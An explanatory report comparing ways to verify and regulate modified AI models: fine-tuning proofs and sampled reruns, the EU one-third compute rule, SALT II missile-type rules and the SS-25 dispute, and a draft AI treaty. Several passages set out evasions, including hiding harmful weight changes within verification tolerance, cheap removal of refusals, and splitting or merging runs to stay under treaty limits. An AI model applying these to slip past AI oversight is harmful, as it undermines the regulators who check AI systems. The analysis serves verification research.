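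These figures are hard to interpret because the description of the experiments doesn't give the base model's name or size. Other research suggests that it was small. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed up to 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-weight model had produced a single token. A training step on 64 long texts takes far more computation than producing one token.

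A proof of training can show what a proof of weight difference can't, such as how many steps the fine-tuner ran and which data were eligible. It doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because it shows that the fine-tuner respected the quotas for each category, but the fine-tuner assigned the categories. Somebody could file examples of harmful answers under "general" and still produce a valid proof, so an inspector would have to examine the data as well.

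### Rerunning a sample of the steps

Jin and colleagues avoid the computation needed to produce proofs by letting the verifier repeat parts of the training. Their system, AFTUNE, is for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a secret model on data they send.

AFTUNE divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few steps. During the run, the company saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends their hashes to the customer. After the run, the customer chooses some blocks at random. A trusted execution environment on the company's premises loads the saved numbers, checks them against the hashes, recomputes the blocks and reports whether the results agree. The customer never sees the weights. The protected memory, which was limited to 16 gigabytes in the experiments, has to hold only one block at a time.

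The recomputed results only have to match within a small tolerance, which allows for rounding differences between chips. This removes a difficulty with the reruns that Scher and Thiergart describe. Jin and colleagues checked whether an attacker could hide a harmful change within this tolerance, and found that planting a flaw took a change many times larger than the rounding errors. Their test used a single change, though, and an attacker might be able to spread a change over many blocks and stay within the tolerance in each.

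Recording made training 18 to 36 percent slower for Llama-3.1-8B and 11 to 28 percent slower for Qwen3-14B, depending on block size. Storing the data is a bigger burden. With medium-sized blocks, 2,048 training examples produced 146 gigabytes for the Llama model, so 100,000 examples would produce about 7 terabytes.

The chance of catching a dishonest company depends on how many blocks its cheating affects. A run of 2,048 examples on the Llama model consists of 128 medium-sized blocks, and checking one block takes the customer about 48 seconds.

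| What the company did | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped half the training steps | 5 percent | 99.3 percent |
| Skipped a quarter of the steps | 5 percent | 87.3 percent |
| Replaced 10 percent of the training data | 20 percent, chosen from all blocks | 35.9 percent |
| Replaced 10 percent of the training data | 10 percent of the blocks that read the data | 97.8 percent |
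| Changed 10 percent of the weights at one step | 50 percent | 50.0 percent |

In the last row, the company altered only one block, and sampling is as weak here as it is against a single edit to a compressed file. To be certain, a customer has to check all 128 blocks, which would take about 1.7 hours of protected computing for a 76-second training run. Several machines could share the work.

AFTUNE's customers supply the training data and know what is in it. But a state fine-tuning its own model would choose the data, so a treaty inspector would need access to it inside the protected environment.

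Both methods of checking the training process require preparation. A fine-tuner who didn't commit to the data or save the intermediate results can't do so afterwards without repeating the run. A proof of weight difference needs only the two sets of weights, so a state could produce one for a model it fine-tuned years before the treaty.

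## The European Union's one-third rule for modified models

When a company modifies someone else's AI model, the European Union uses the amount of computation that went into the change to decide whether the company takes on legal duties for the result.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. A company that develops such a model and puts it on the European market is its provider. Providers must document the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Some of the most advanced models are classed as models "with systemic risk", and their providers must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is normally in this class.

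The Act mentions that people may fine-tune models "into new models", but it doesn't specify when this happens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill the gap. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is

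C_modification > C_original / 3

where C is the training compute in FLOP. The Commission calls this criterion "indicative", so it can still decide individual cases differently.

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified one normally does too, and the modifier takes on the stricter duties.

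The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act and aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the law firm Mayer Brown's summary of the amendments, *EU AI Act News* (2026), lists no change to the rule for modifiers.

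### Where the line falls for a 70-billion-weight model

For some large language models of the dense type, the Commission accepts the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per weight to process a token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

Training a dense model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone else could modify the model using up to a third of that, 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, without exceeding the threshold.

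| Training | Tokens | FLOP | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 100 percent |
| The one-third line | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | 33 percent |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 | 0.007 percent |
| A small fine-tuning run | 5 million | 2.1 × 10^18 | 0.00003 percent |

The fine-tuning run on a billion tokens would have to be 5,000 times as long to reach the threshold. The Commission allows a 30 percent error in compute estimates, so the true threshold for this model could be between 3.5 and 6.5 trillion tokens.

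The Commission made the threshold relative so that models of different sizes would get equal treatment. Training on a given amount of data takes more computation for a large model, so modifiers of large models would reach a fixed threshold with less data. With a relative threshold, the number of weights cancels out, and modifiers reach the threshold when they train on a third of the original number of tokens. Models of different sizes therefore get equal treatment only if their developers used the same amount of data. In the Commission's own annex, one model has 600 million weights and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its threshold is 12 trillion tokens. Another has 2.5 billion weights and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, so its threshold is 4 trillion.

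### When the modifier doesn't know the original compute

Many developers don't publish how much computation they used. The guidelines provide substitute thresholds, but a modifier may use them only if it can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it.

| Original model | Substitute threshold |
|---|---|
| Has systemic risk | A third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Any other general-purpose model | A third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

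The figure of 10^23 is the compute above which the Commission normally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose.

The substitute thresholds are usually much stricter than the ordinary one-third threshold. The 70-billion-weight model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so the lower substitute would apply unless the Commission had designated the model as having systemic risk. A modifier who couldn't estimate the model's training compute would then reach the threshold after training on 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the substitute is 50 times lower than one-third of the actual training compute. Companies that build on other people's models therefore have a reason to prefer developers who disclose their training compute.

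One of the substitutes depends on the 10^25 threshold, which is in dispute. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Raising it would raise the substitute threshold too.

### Further training by the original provider

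The one-third threshold applies only to those other than the original provider. If the provider trains its model further, or pays someone else to do so, the Commission considers the result the same model, however much computation the training used. The model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release. The provider of the 70-billion-weight model could train it on another 20 trillion tokens and sell it under a new name, and it would still legally be the same model.

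The Commission had first planned to treat both groups more alike. Its April 2025 draft, summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), set a fixed threshold of a third of 10^22 FLOP. A provider that used more compute than this to modify its own model would have created a distinct model. A 70-billion-weight model would reach the threshold after further training on only about 8 billion tokens.

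The European Commission explains on its AI Act help desk why it gave this up. Developers constantly make small changes to released models, and they often market a more heavily retrained version as a new model. The Commission found it hard to say which changes matter, so "for now" it counts all versions that a provider makes from one pre-training run as the same model, to provide legal certainty.

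The provider must still keep the documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, continue assessing the dangers for as long as the model is in use. But it may have more time to comply, because models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, and the Commission acknowledges that this grace period may cover a version released today.

It can be unclear who is modifying a model, for example when a customer fine-tunes it through the provider's online service without holding the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

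This broad idea of a model suits a law that assigns responsibility, because the original provider remains responsible for both versions when the Commission treats them as the same model. Under a treaty that lists permitted models, treating them as the same model would extend the old version's permission to the new one, perhaps without new tests.

### Several modifiers in a row

Suppose company B trains the 70-billion-weight model on 4.5 trillion further tokens, company C does the same to B's version, and company D does the same to C's. Each uses 30 percent of the original compute, so by the one-third criterion none of them becomes a provider. Yet together they have trained D's model on 13.5 trillion tokens, almost as many as the original provider used.

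Treating each company's starting point as the "original model" would make this worse, because the threshold would rise from 5 trillion tokens for B to 6.5 trillion for C and 8 trillion for D. If the rule instead added up all outside training since the last version with its own provider, C would be the first to cross the threshold, because its model has had 9 trillion tokens of such training. C would then need reliable records from B to calculate the total.

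The guidelines also leave unclear whether the compute from one company's successive changes is added together under the one-third rule. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes this gap and advises companies to keep a running total, because the AI Act counts compute cumulatively elsewhere.

The April draft did have a cumulative test for models without systemic risk. If the original training and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the modifier would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk. Someone who added 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 would have met this test. The Commission left the test out of the final section on modifiers. Under that section, the threshold for the same model is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so this modifier would no longer become a provider by compute alone.

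### Merges and distilled models

Merging takes almost no computation. The Commission counts the compute used to train the parent models towards a merged model's total, but doesn't explain how to apply the one-third criterion to a merge. Suppose a company averages the 70-billion-weight model with a version that someone else fine-tuned on a billion tokens.

| What counts as the modification | FLOP | Over the line? |
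|---|---|---|
| Only the averaging | Almost none | No |
| The other version's fine-tuning | 4.2 × 10^20 | No |
| All the training behind the other version | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes, by a factor of three |

If only the compute used for averaging counted, no merge would reach the one-third threshold. Counting all the training behind the other version would make the company a provider even for this trivial merge, because the shared pre-training would count as part of the modification. Counting only the training that the two parents don't share avoids both results, but the company would have to know the parents' lineage.

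When a company distills a model by fine-tuning it on another model's answers, the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train that other model, the teacher, toward the threshold. If systemic risk is at issue, the company must include the compute used to generate answers that aren't public, including those it discards.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe distillation and similar methods as ways around compute thresholds in general. They estimate that reusing an existing model can save up to about nine-tenths of the training compute, and they recommend that regulators account for this when calculating a model's total compute. A one-third criterion that leaves out the teacher model's compute has the same weakness.

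### Cheap changes with large effects

Compute is a particularly poor guide to changes in safety. Casper and colleagues noted that fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals can cost tens of dollars. If such fine-tuning took five million tokens, it would use a millionth of the compute that the one-third threshold allows for the 70-billion-weight model.

In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, compliance professionals Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) object that the threshold may miss modifications that take little compute but substantially change a model's risks, and that it is hard for modifiers to measure. They cite Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who would judge modifications by the kind of change made. Hacker and Holweg class fine-tuning, distillation, changes to the core architecture and removing safeguards by manipulating parameters as substantial where they change a model's behaviour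 or risks. Writing new instructions for a model or connecting it to a company's documents would usually be insubstantial.

Because the compute criterion is only indicative, the European Commission could in principle apply the general test directly to a dangerous change that takes little compute. Whether it would do so is uncertain. The Commission's *General FAQ* makes the criterion sound decisive, since it states that companies become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute.

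The general test may not cover the removal of refusals. Removing them makes a model's existing abilities easier to misuse, but it doesn't make the model more general or give it new abilities. That leaves systemic risk, which the Commission links to a model's capabilities. The Commission doesn't let a provider avoid the systemic-risk class by pointing to its safeguards, so one could argue that removing safeguards isn't a significant change. The opposing argument is that a model that helps with weapons is plainly riskier than one that refuses, whichever class it belongs to.

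Capabilities can also change well below the one-third threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos compared three families of fine-tuned models with their base models, including Minerva, which Google fine-tuned for mathematics. Fine-tuning used less than 10 percent of the original compute in every case, but it could greatly improve performance, especially on narrow tasks. For general performance, they estimate that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant gain of about 2 percent once it reaches 14.4 percent of the original compute. They therefore proposed that the United States count fine-tuning towards its own reporting threshold when it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute. They caution that their estimates of compute savings come from experiments not designed for this purpose.

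A threshold of 15 percent would still be far above the compute used in ordinary fine-tuning. The 70-billion-weight model would reach it at 2.25 trillion tokens, more than 2,000 times the billion-token run. Any compute threshold low enough to cover the removal of refusals would also cover harmless fine-tuning.

### Why the Commission accepted a high threshold

The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It chose compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily, whereas nobody can list in advance all the abilities that would make a model general-purpose. It expects a modification above one third to involve enough new data to matter for copyright and documentation, and to change systemic risk in ways the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee. These are plausible reasons for a high threshold, but the guidelines cite no measurements that support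 one third over, say, a fifth.

The Commission also wanted most companies to be able to adapt models without extra paperwork. It expected few modifications to meet the threshold in 2025 and described the criterion as primarily forward-looking.

Orrick notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that a modification below the threshold complies. By implication, it is the original provider, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. But the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider what they changed, so the official documentation may no longer describe the model accurately. Orrick recommends that providers use contracts to require reports and secure audit rights. This is harder for open models, because a provider can lose its open-source exemptions if its licence restricts modification too much.

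*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains why neither original developers nor modifiers can easily take full responsibility. Original developers can't predict every modification, and modifiers may know too little about the underlying model to find the risks they create. The researchers expect that governments will have to require original developers to guard against dangerous modifications, for example by restricting which changes customers can make. They would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

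An inspector could check the one-third rule only with training records or a proof of the training steps, because the weights alone don't show how much computation went into changing them.

### California's vetoed definition of a derivative

California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have defined derivatives explicitly. Pistillo and Villalobos write that the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and that it classified what people might do with them.

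| What someone does with a covered model | Result under SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| Copies it unchanged | Derivative |
| Modifies it after training, other than by fine-tuning | Derivative |
| Combines it with other software | Derivative |
| Fine-tunes it with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, for over $10 million | Derivative |
| Fine-tunes it with 3 × 10^25 operations or more, for over $10 million | New covered model |

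The dividing line of 3 × 10^25 operations was 30 percent of the smallest covered model's training compute, close to the EU's one-third threshold. But because the line was fixed, it would have been only 3 percent for a model trained with 10^27 operations.

Read literally, the list leaves out models fine-tuned for less than $10 million. They would have been neither derivatives nor new covered models, even though an unchanged copy with the same hash as the original would have been a derivative. The definition also includes only copies, so a student model distilled from a covered model would not have been a derivative. It would have been covered only if its own training was large enough.

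An earlier version of the bill, from May 2024, came closer to measuring what a model can do. It covered any model trained with enough computation that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The legislature replaced this with the fixed figures. In his veto message, Newsom questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations rather than on a system's actual risks.

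## How arms control separated a modified missile from a new type

The European Commission judges a modification to an AI model mainly by the computation used to make it. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to decide whether a modified nuclear missile was a new type by measuring the missile itself.

In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting strategic offensive arms. It limited the number of launchers and bombers, and was also meant to slow the improvement of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), land-based missiles with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. Each side could keep modernising the ICBMs it had tested by 1 May 1979, but could add only one new type, which had to be a light missile.

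### The five percent rule

A missile counted as a new type if it differed from the ICBMs tested by that date in any of these respects:

- the number of stages
- the type of propellant in any stage, liquid or solid
- the length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, by more than 5 percent

Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile. Throw-weight is the weight of its useful load, which consists of the warheads in their protective shells (re-entry vehicles), the devices that aim and release them, and any decoys or other aids for getting past missile defences.

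The limits on length, diameter and launch weight worked together. A missile 20 metres long could grow to 21 metres. If its diameter also grew by 5 percent, its volume would increase by almost 16 percent, but the launch-weight limit would keep the designers from filling all the extra space with fuel. Small changes couldn't accumulate, because every version was compared with the 1979 baseline. If each version had been compared with the one before, ten weight increases of 5 percent would have made a missile 63 percent heavier.

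A missile could become more than 5 percent lighter without counting as a new type if its owner had removed warheads or decoys, even if the owner also loaded less propellant to match.

The one permitted new type had no predecessor to use as a baseline, so the negotiators let its designers set one during testing. The first launch fixed the number of stages and the propellants. The other four values became fixed at the 25th launch, or at the last launch before deployment if that came sooner, and later missiles had to stay within 5 percent of them. During the last twelve of those launches, none of these four values could vary by more than 10 percent.

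A missile's ancestry did not affect its legal classification. Even a missile designed from scratch was legally a modification if it was close enough to any existing type, as the arms control scholar Gloria Duffy points out in a passage quoted by Everard in *Arms Control Discourse*.

The treaty dealt with bombers differently. An aircraft of a heavy bomber type was exempt from the limits only if differences detectable from outside the country showed that it couldn't do a heavy bomber's job, so the owner had to make those differences visible. In 1985 the Soviet Union said it had converted 15 Bison bombers into tankers, but the United States didn't accept the claim because nothing on the outside of the aircraft confirmed it, according to Arkin, Burrows and colleagues in *Nuclear weapons*, a chapter of the 1986 SIPRI Yearbook.

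### Why five percent

The Carter administration first wanted to ban nearly all modifications, including changes to guidance systems and re-entry vehicles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) explains that the Pentagon and the Soviet military both objected because they were planning improvements. American officials also realised they would have trouble detecting changes of less than 5 percent from aerial photographs and remote monitoring. The two delegations agreed on the substance of the rule in 1978.

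The tolerance therefore reflected what each side could measure from a distance, not how much change would matter in a war. One American official expected the Soviets to make "endless, elegant modifications within a strict set of parameters". Ralph Earle, who had helped negotiate the treaty, later called the restriction on new types only "a gesture" towards the limits on quality that Washington had wanted.

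After the two sides agreed on 5 percent, the Soviet delegation proposed restricting only increases, which would have allowed any number of smaller missiles. American analysts suspected an attempt to create a loophole, and the final text restricts changes in both directions.

### The SS-25

In October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing a ten-warhead missile that the Americans called the SS-24, and declared it as its one new type. On 8 February 1983 it tested another missile, the SS-25, from the same site. The SS-25 had three stages, solid fuel and a single warhead, and it could travel by road. When the Americans asked about it, the Soviets said it was a modernised SS-13.

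The SS-13 was an obscure choice. The Soviet Union first tested it in 1965 and deployed only 60 because of problems with its guidance and motor. But like the SS-25, it had three stages, solid fuel and one warhead, so the two missiles matched on the features where no difference was allowed.

The US position hardened over two years. In March 1983, President Reagan said it was difficult to find hard evidence of a violation, and in January 1984 his administration alleged a probable one. By February 1985, the White House claimed in *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) that two years of tests had provided "convincing evidence" that the SS-25 was a prohibited second new type. The objection rested on throw-weight, as State Department official Timbie told his superiors that March in *The SS–X–24 and SS–X–25* (1985).

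The White House's fallback charge was that the SS-25's re-entry vehicle was too light for the missile's throw-weight. For an existing single-warhead missile with a device for aiming its warhead, SALT II required the re-entry vehicle to make up at least half the throw-weight, so that a state could not leave room for more warheads and add them later. The Americans estimated the SS-25's share at between 40 and 50 percent. Even if they were right, the military danger was small, because at 45 percent two re-entry vehicles would take up 90 percent of the throw-weight and leave only 10 percent for the equipment to aim and release them.

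### Two ways to weigh a missile

American officials gave different figures for the excess throw-weight, both far above the limit. Everard cites an estimate that the SS-25 could carry about 90 percent more than the SS-13. In June 1986 the US arms control agency put the difference at 50 percent, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986).

Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, replied the same month that the Americans had counted the two missiles differently. He said they had left out the SS-13's warhead guidance device and its aids for penetrating missile defences, although the treaty's definition included them. They had also counted test instruments on the SS-25 that the deployed missile would not carry.

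Some invented weights show how much this could matter:

| | Older missile | Newer missile |
|---|---|---|
| Re-entry vehicle | 500 kg | 420 kg |
| Guidance or aiming device | 120 kg | 310 kg |
| Penetration aids | 80 kg | none |
| Test instruments | none | 170 kg |
| **Total, counted the American way** | **500 kg** | **900 kg** |
| **Total, counted the Soviet way** | **700 kg** | **730 kg** |

The newer missile fails both tests by the American count, in which it has 80 percent more throw-weight than the older missile and its re-entry vehicle makes up 47 percent of the load. It passes both by the Soviet count, which puts the increase in throw-weight at 4 percent and the re-entry vehicle's share of the load at 58 percent.

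But the Soviet explanations didn't fit together well. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviets had earlier implied that some tests used an instrument package lighter than the real re-entry vehicle. That would help with the 50 percent rule, but it would also mean that the deployed missile carried more than the test missile, which would make the throw-weight problem worse.

Outside experts found the American case plausible but incomplete. The staff of the Arms Control Association, quoted by Everard, said it would remain weak until the administration explained why it had excluded some of the SS-13's devices and included the SS-25's instruments. A Stanford group saw a small chance that the real difference was within 5 percent. It concluded that a literal reading of the treaty favoured the Soviets and a common-sense reading favoured the Americans. Even Secretary of State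 George Shultz conceded on television that a lawyer might find the SS-25 consistent with the treaty's language.

### Why the dispute went nowhere

The two governments had agreed on a baseline date but had never exchanged the baseline measurements. The United States had incomplete data on the SS-13's launch-weight and throw-weight because the Soviet Union had tested the missile in the mid-1960s, when American surveillance was poorer. The Soviets would not disclose the figures. The Federation of American Scientists argued that negotiators with more foresight would have listed which old missiles each side could modernise.

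Data on the new missile were also scarce. A test missile radios measurements of its performance to the ground, usually over 40 to 60 channels, and the Soviets encrypted much of this telemetry. SALT II prohibited encryption only when it impeded verification. When the Americans complained, the Soviets asked which channels the United States needed, but answering would have revealed how it monitored the tests.

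SALT II left such disputes to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that the two countries had set up in the 1970s. Duffy writes that it discussed the SS-25 without making progress. Everard blames the Reagan administration's unwillingness to use the commission for its intended purpose, but by Duffy's account neither side offered much that the commission could use. The Americans apparently just demanded an end to the programme, and the Soviets offered no useful data about the SS-13.

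The Soviet Union had deployed 45 SS-25s by the end of 1985. To make room for them, it was retiring SS-11s instead of the SS-13s that the new missiles supposedly modernised. The treaty didn't require a modernised missile to replace the type it resembled, though the choice looked odd. In 1986 Reagan cited Soviet violations when he announced that the United States would exceed SALT II's numerical limits. The US Senate had never ratified the treaty, and both governments had been observing it only as a political commitment. In a December 1987 report to the leaders of Congress, Reagan wrote that the country had put SALT II behind it, and he no longer included the treaty in his account of Soviet violations.

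The argument had also been about the SS-25's extra throw-weight, which Duffy considered minor. In Duffy's view, the missile mattered mainly because it was mobile and therefore hard to destroy. Mobility was not among the features that defined a new type.

### The START I definition

The two countries signed their next treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, START I, in July 1991. It kept the idea of a measured tolerance but changed most of the numbers.

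| Feature | New type under SALT II | New type under START I |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any change | Any change |
| Type of propellant | Any change | Any change |
| Length | Over 5 percent | 10 percent or more, for the missile without its front section or for the first stage |
| Diameter | Over 5 percent, at the widest point | 5 percent or more, for the first stage |
| Launch-weight | Over 5 percent | 10 percent or more |
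| Throw-weight | Over 5 percent | An increase of 21 percent or more, if the first stage's length also changes by 5 percent or more |

The two sides had again disagreed about throw-weight. The American negotiator Edward Rowny recalls in *Engineer Memoirs* that the Soviets refused to let it count towards the definition of a new type, although he considered it the best measure of what a missile could do. The final wording looks like a compromise, because an increase in throw-weight made a missile a new type only if the length of the first stage, which an inspector can measure directly, had also changed.

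The definition had a different purpose in START I, which allowed new types, except of heavy missiles, and distinguished them from existing types mainly to count warheads. An existing type was counted as carrying the number of warheads listed in the treaty's data, while a new type was normally counted as carrying the largest number its owner had tested on it. A state could therefore gain by presenting an old missile as a new type with fewer warheads. The wider tolerances made that harder, because a missile had to change more before it counted as new.

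START I also replaced the ban on light re-entry vehicles with a counting rule. The minimum warhead count for a new single-warhead missile was 40 percent of its throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle, rounded down. With a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms and a re-entry vehicle of 150 kilograms, that is 400/150 = 2.67, so the owner could still build the missile but had to count it as carrying at least two warheads, even though it carried only one.

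The drafters dealt with several of the problems that had prolonged the SS-25 dispute. They defined throw-weight in more detail and counted the telemetry package toward it, as the Americans had done with the SS-25. At Soviet insistence, they left out the shroud that protects the front of the missile. The parties exchanged technical data on each type and recordings of test telemetry, banned encryption of the telemetry in most cases, and let inspectors measure missiles. They also created a commission to handle disputes.

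The exchanged data listed the SS-13 and the SS-25 as separate types, with throw-weights of 600 and 1,000 kilograms. The SS-25's throw-weight was therefore 67 percent greater, an increase that falls between the two American estimates. These figures follow START I's counting method, so they don't strictly settle the argument under SALT II. But for the SS-25 to come within 5 percent of the SS-13, the choice of method would have to account for about 370 kilograms, which makes the Soviet claim hard to believe.

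The missile treaties suggest that a treaty on AI models, such as the draft discussed next, would need a baseline with recorded values, an agreed way to measure changes and a body that both sides are willing to use when they disagree. But measurements would reveal less about a model than about a missile. A missile's size and weight tightly limit how far it can carry a given load, whereas two models with very similar parameters can behave quite differently.

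## A draft AI treaty that limits further training

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with notes on every article. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead other states in halting the development of more capable AI. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that AI far smarter than humans could wipe out humanity.

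Scher and colleagues propose limiting how much computation anyone may use to change an AI model, whatever the change does to it. Missile negotiators compared a modified missile with an older one, but this proposal includes no such comparison for models.

### Three limits on training

The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters (its weights) using gradient-based or other search or learning methods. This includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own answers. Pre-training is the run that first optimises the weights on large datasets, before any adaptation to a particular task or field. Post-training is any later run. All training of an AI that existed before the treaty took effect also counts as post-training.

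| FLOP in one run | Tokens for a 70-billion-weight model | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Up to 24 billion | No oversight | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | 24 to 240 billion | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | 240 billion to 2.4 trillion | Needs approval | Banned |
| Over 10^24 | Over 2.4 trillion | Banned | Banned |

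The token figures again assume six operations per weight per token. Developers can't get under a limit by switching to a shorter number format, because the draft counts the actual operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore still counts as one operation.

Scher and colleagues set a separate limit for post-training because of the models that already exist. By their count, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released the weights of many, and no treaty could stop people from running them. But the drafters think states could prevent large modifications to these models.

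The limit is strict compared with the EU's one-third rule. For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, 10^23 FLOP is 1.6 percent of the original computation. Because the limit is a fixed number, it is looser for small models. A model with 7 billion weights and the same training data could be trained on another 2.4 trillion tokens, which is 16 percent of the original amount.

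The post-training limit is also harder to enforce than the limit on new models. The draft allows unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100 chips or their equivalent. By the drafters' estimate, such a cluster would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which makes it impractical for building a large new model. But it would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days.

The limit is ten times higher for a run that starts from random weights than for one that starts from existing weights. A developer who wanted to give an old model 5 × 10^23 FLOP of further training could therefore claim to be training a new one. Zhu and colleagues' independence tests could expose the false claim if the inspector had both sets of weights. The definitions are less clear about a hybrid that copies half its layers from an old model and starts the rest from random values. The notes add some confusion by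 describing the 10^23 limit as meant for models older than the treaty, although the definition of post-training also covers models trained under it.

### No list of models

None of the other articles contains a list of permitted models, a weight hash or a rule for deciding when two models are the same. Article V requires a register of chip clusters, with their locations and serial numbers. Article VII lets inspectors monitor the chips to distinguish permitted uses, such as running existing models, from prohibited training, but it has no provision for identifying which model is running. Article XIII provides for tests of models made within the limits, mainly to show whether the limits need revising. An appendix sketches steps that could lead up to the treaty, including yearly confidential reports between the United States and China on their most consequential AI systems, which would exclude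 the weights.

One advantage of doing without a list is that a compressed copy, a file in another format and a model with its hidden units shuffled raise no legal question, because nobody has trained anything. The 198 compressed files in Liu and Tsai's census, for example, would need no entries.

The disadvantage is that inspectors who find an unfamiliar model in use have nothing to compare it with, so they would have to work out from training records whether it was made legally.

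### How a large fine-tuning run gets approval

An inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body would run the system. It would answer to an Executive Council on which the United States and China each have a veto. Suppose a company wants to train the 70-billion-weight model on another 100 billion tokens, which would take 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

1. Before the run starts, the company's government reports it to the inspectorate, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP.
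2. The inspectorate's staff examine the code and data under supervision, either on site or through a secure system. If they don't get enough access, the inspectorate can refuse the run.
3. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. Both must approve the run in writing, and either can demand changes.
4. The inspectorate approves in advance a set of small changes that the company may make to the training procedure along the way. The company reports each one it makes.
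5. The inspectorate can request checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, as well as the finished model. It can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

The small changes in step 4 are changes to the procedure, such as the learning rate, so they don't cover derivatives of the finished model. The whitelist could matter more. The draft leaves its contents to the inspectorate, which could admit ordinary fine-tuning and leave out other ways of making derivatives.

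The inspectorate could compare the archived checkpoints with models in use by matching hashes or weight fingerprints. But the draft is inconsistent about who could see the checkpoints. Article XIII denies states access to models they didn't train unless the owner agrees, but Article X requires the inspectorate to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A government would want to settle this before handing over its weights.

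### Changes that escape the limits

Repeated runs are the simplest way around the limits. Training the 70-billion-weight model on 20 billion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which nobody has to report. Thirteen such runs, each continuing from the last, add up to 1.1 × 10^23, more than the draft allows in one post-training run. SALT II avoided this problem by comparing every version of a missile with the 1979 baseline, but the draft has no rule for adding runs together. An inspector could argue that the thirteen runs form a single computational process, and Scher and colleagues' summary of the plan describes the limits in terms of total training FLOP, but the articles apply them run by run. Article VIII restricts research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds, but stopping and restarting training takes no research. Inspectors would probably notice the pattern in a declared facility,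 but the thirteen runs could also be done on 16 unmonitored H100s in about 80 days.

A merge made by averaging weights isn't a training run, because averaging doesn't optimise anything. Thirteen teams could each fine-tune a copy of the model on a different 20 billion tokens, and someone could then merge the results without reporting anything. The merged model might learn less than one trained on all the data in sequence, since averaging dilutes each team's changes. Methods that search for the best mixing ratios probably do count as training, because the definition includes search, but they would usually stay far below 10^22 FLOP.

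Small edits fall even further below the monitoring threshold, and a five-million-token run to remove a model's refusals would use almost 5,000 times less computation than the threshold amount. The inspectorate couldn't use its power to test the resulting model either, because that power applies to models made through declared training, and nobody has to declare a run this small. This would be a serious gap in a treaty against misuse, but the draft is meant to prevent superintelligence, and removing refusals doesn't make a model more capable.

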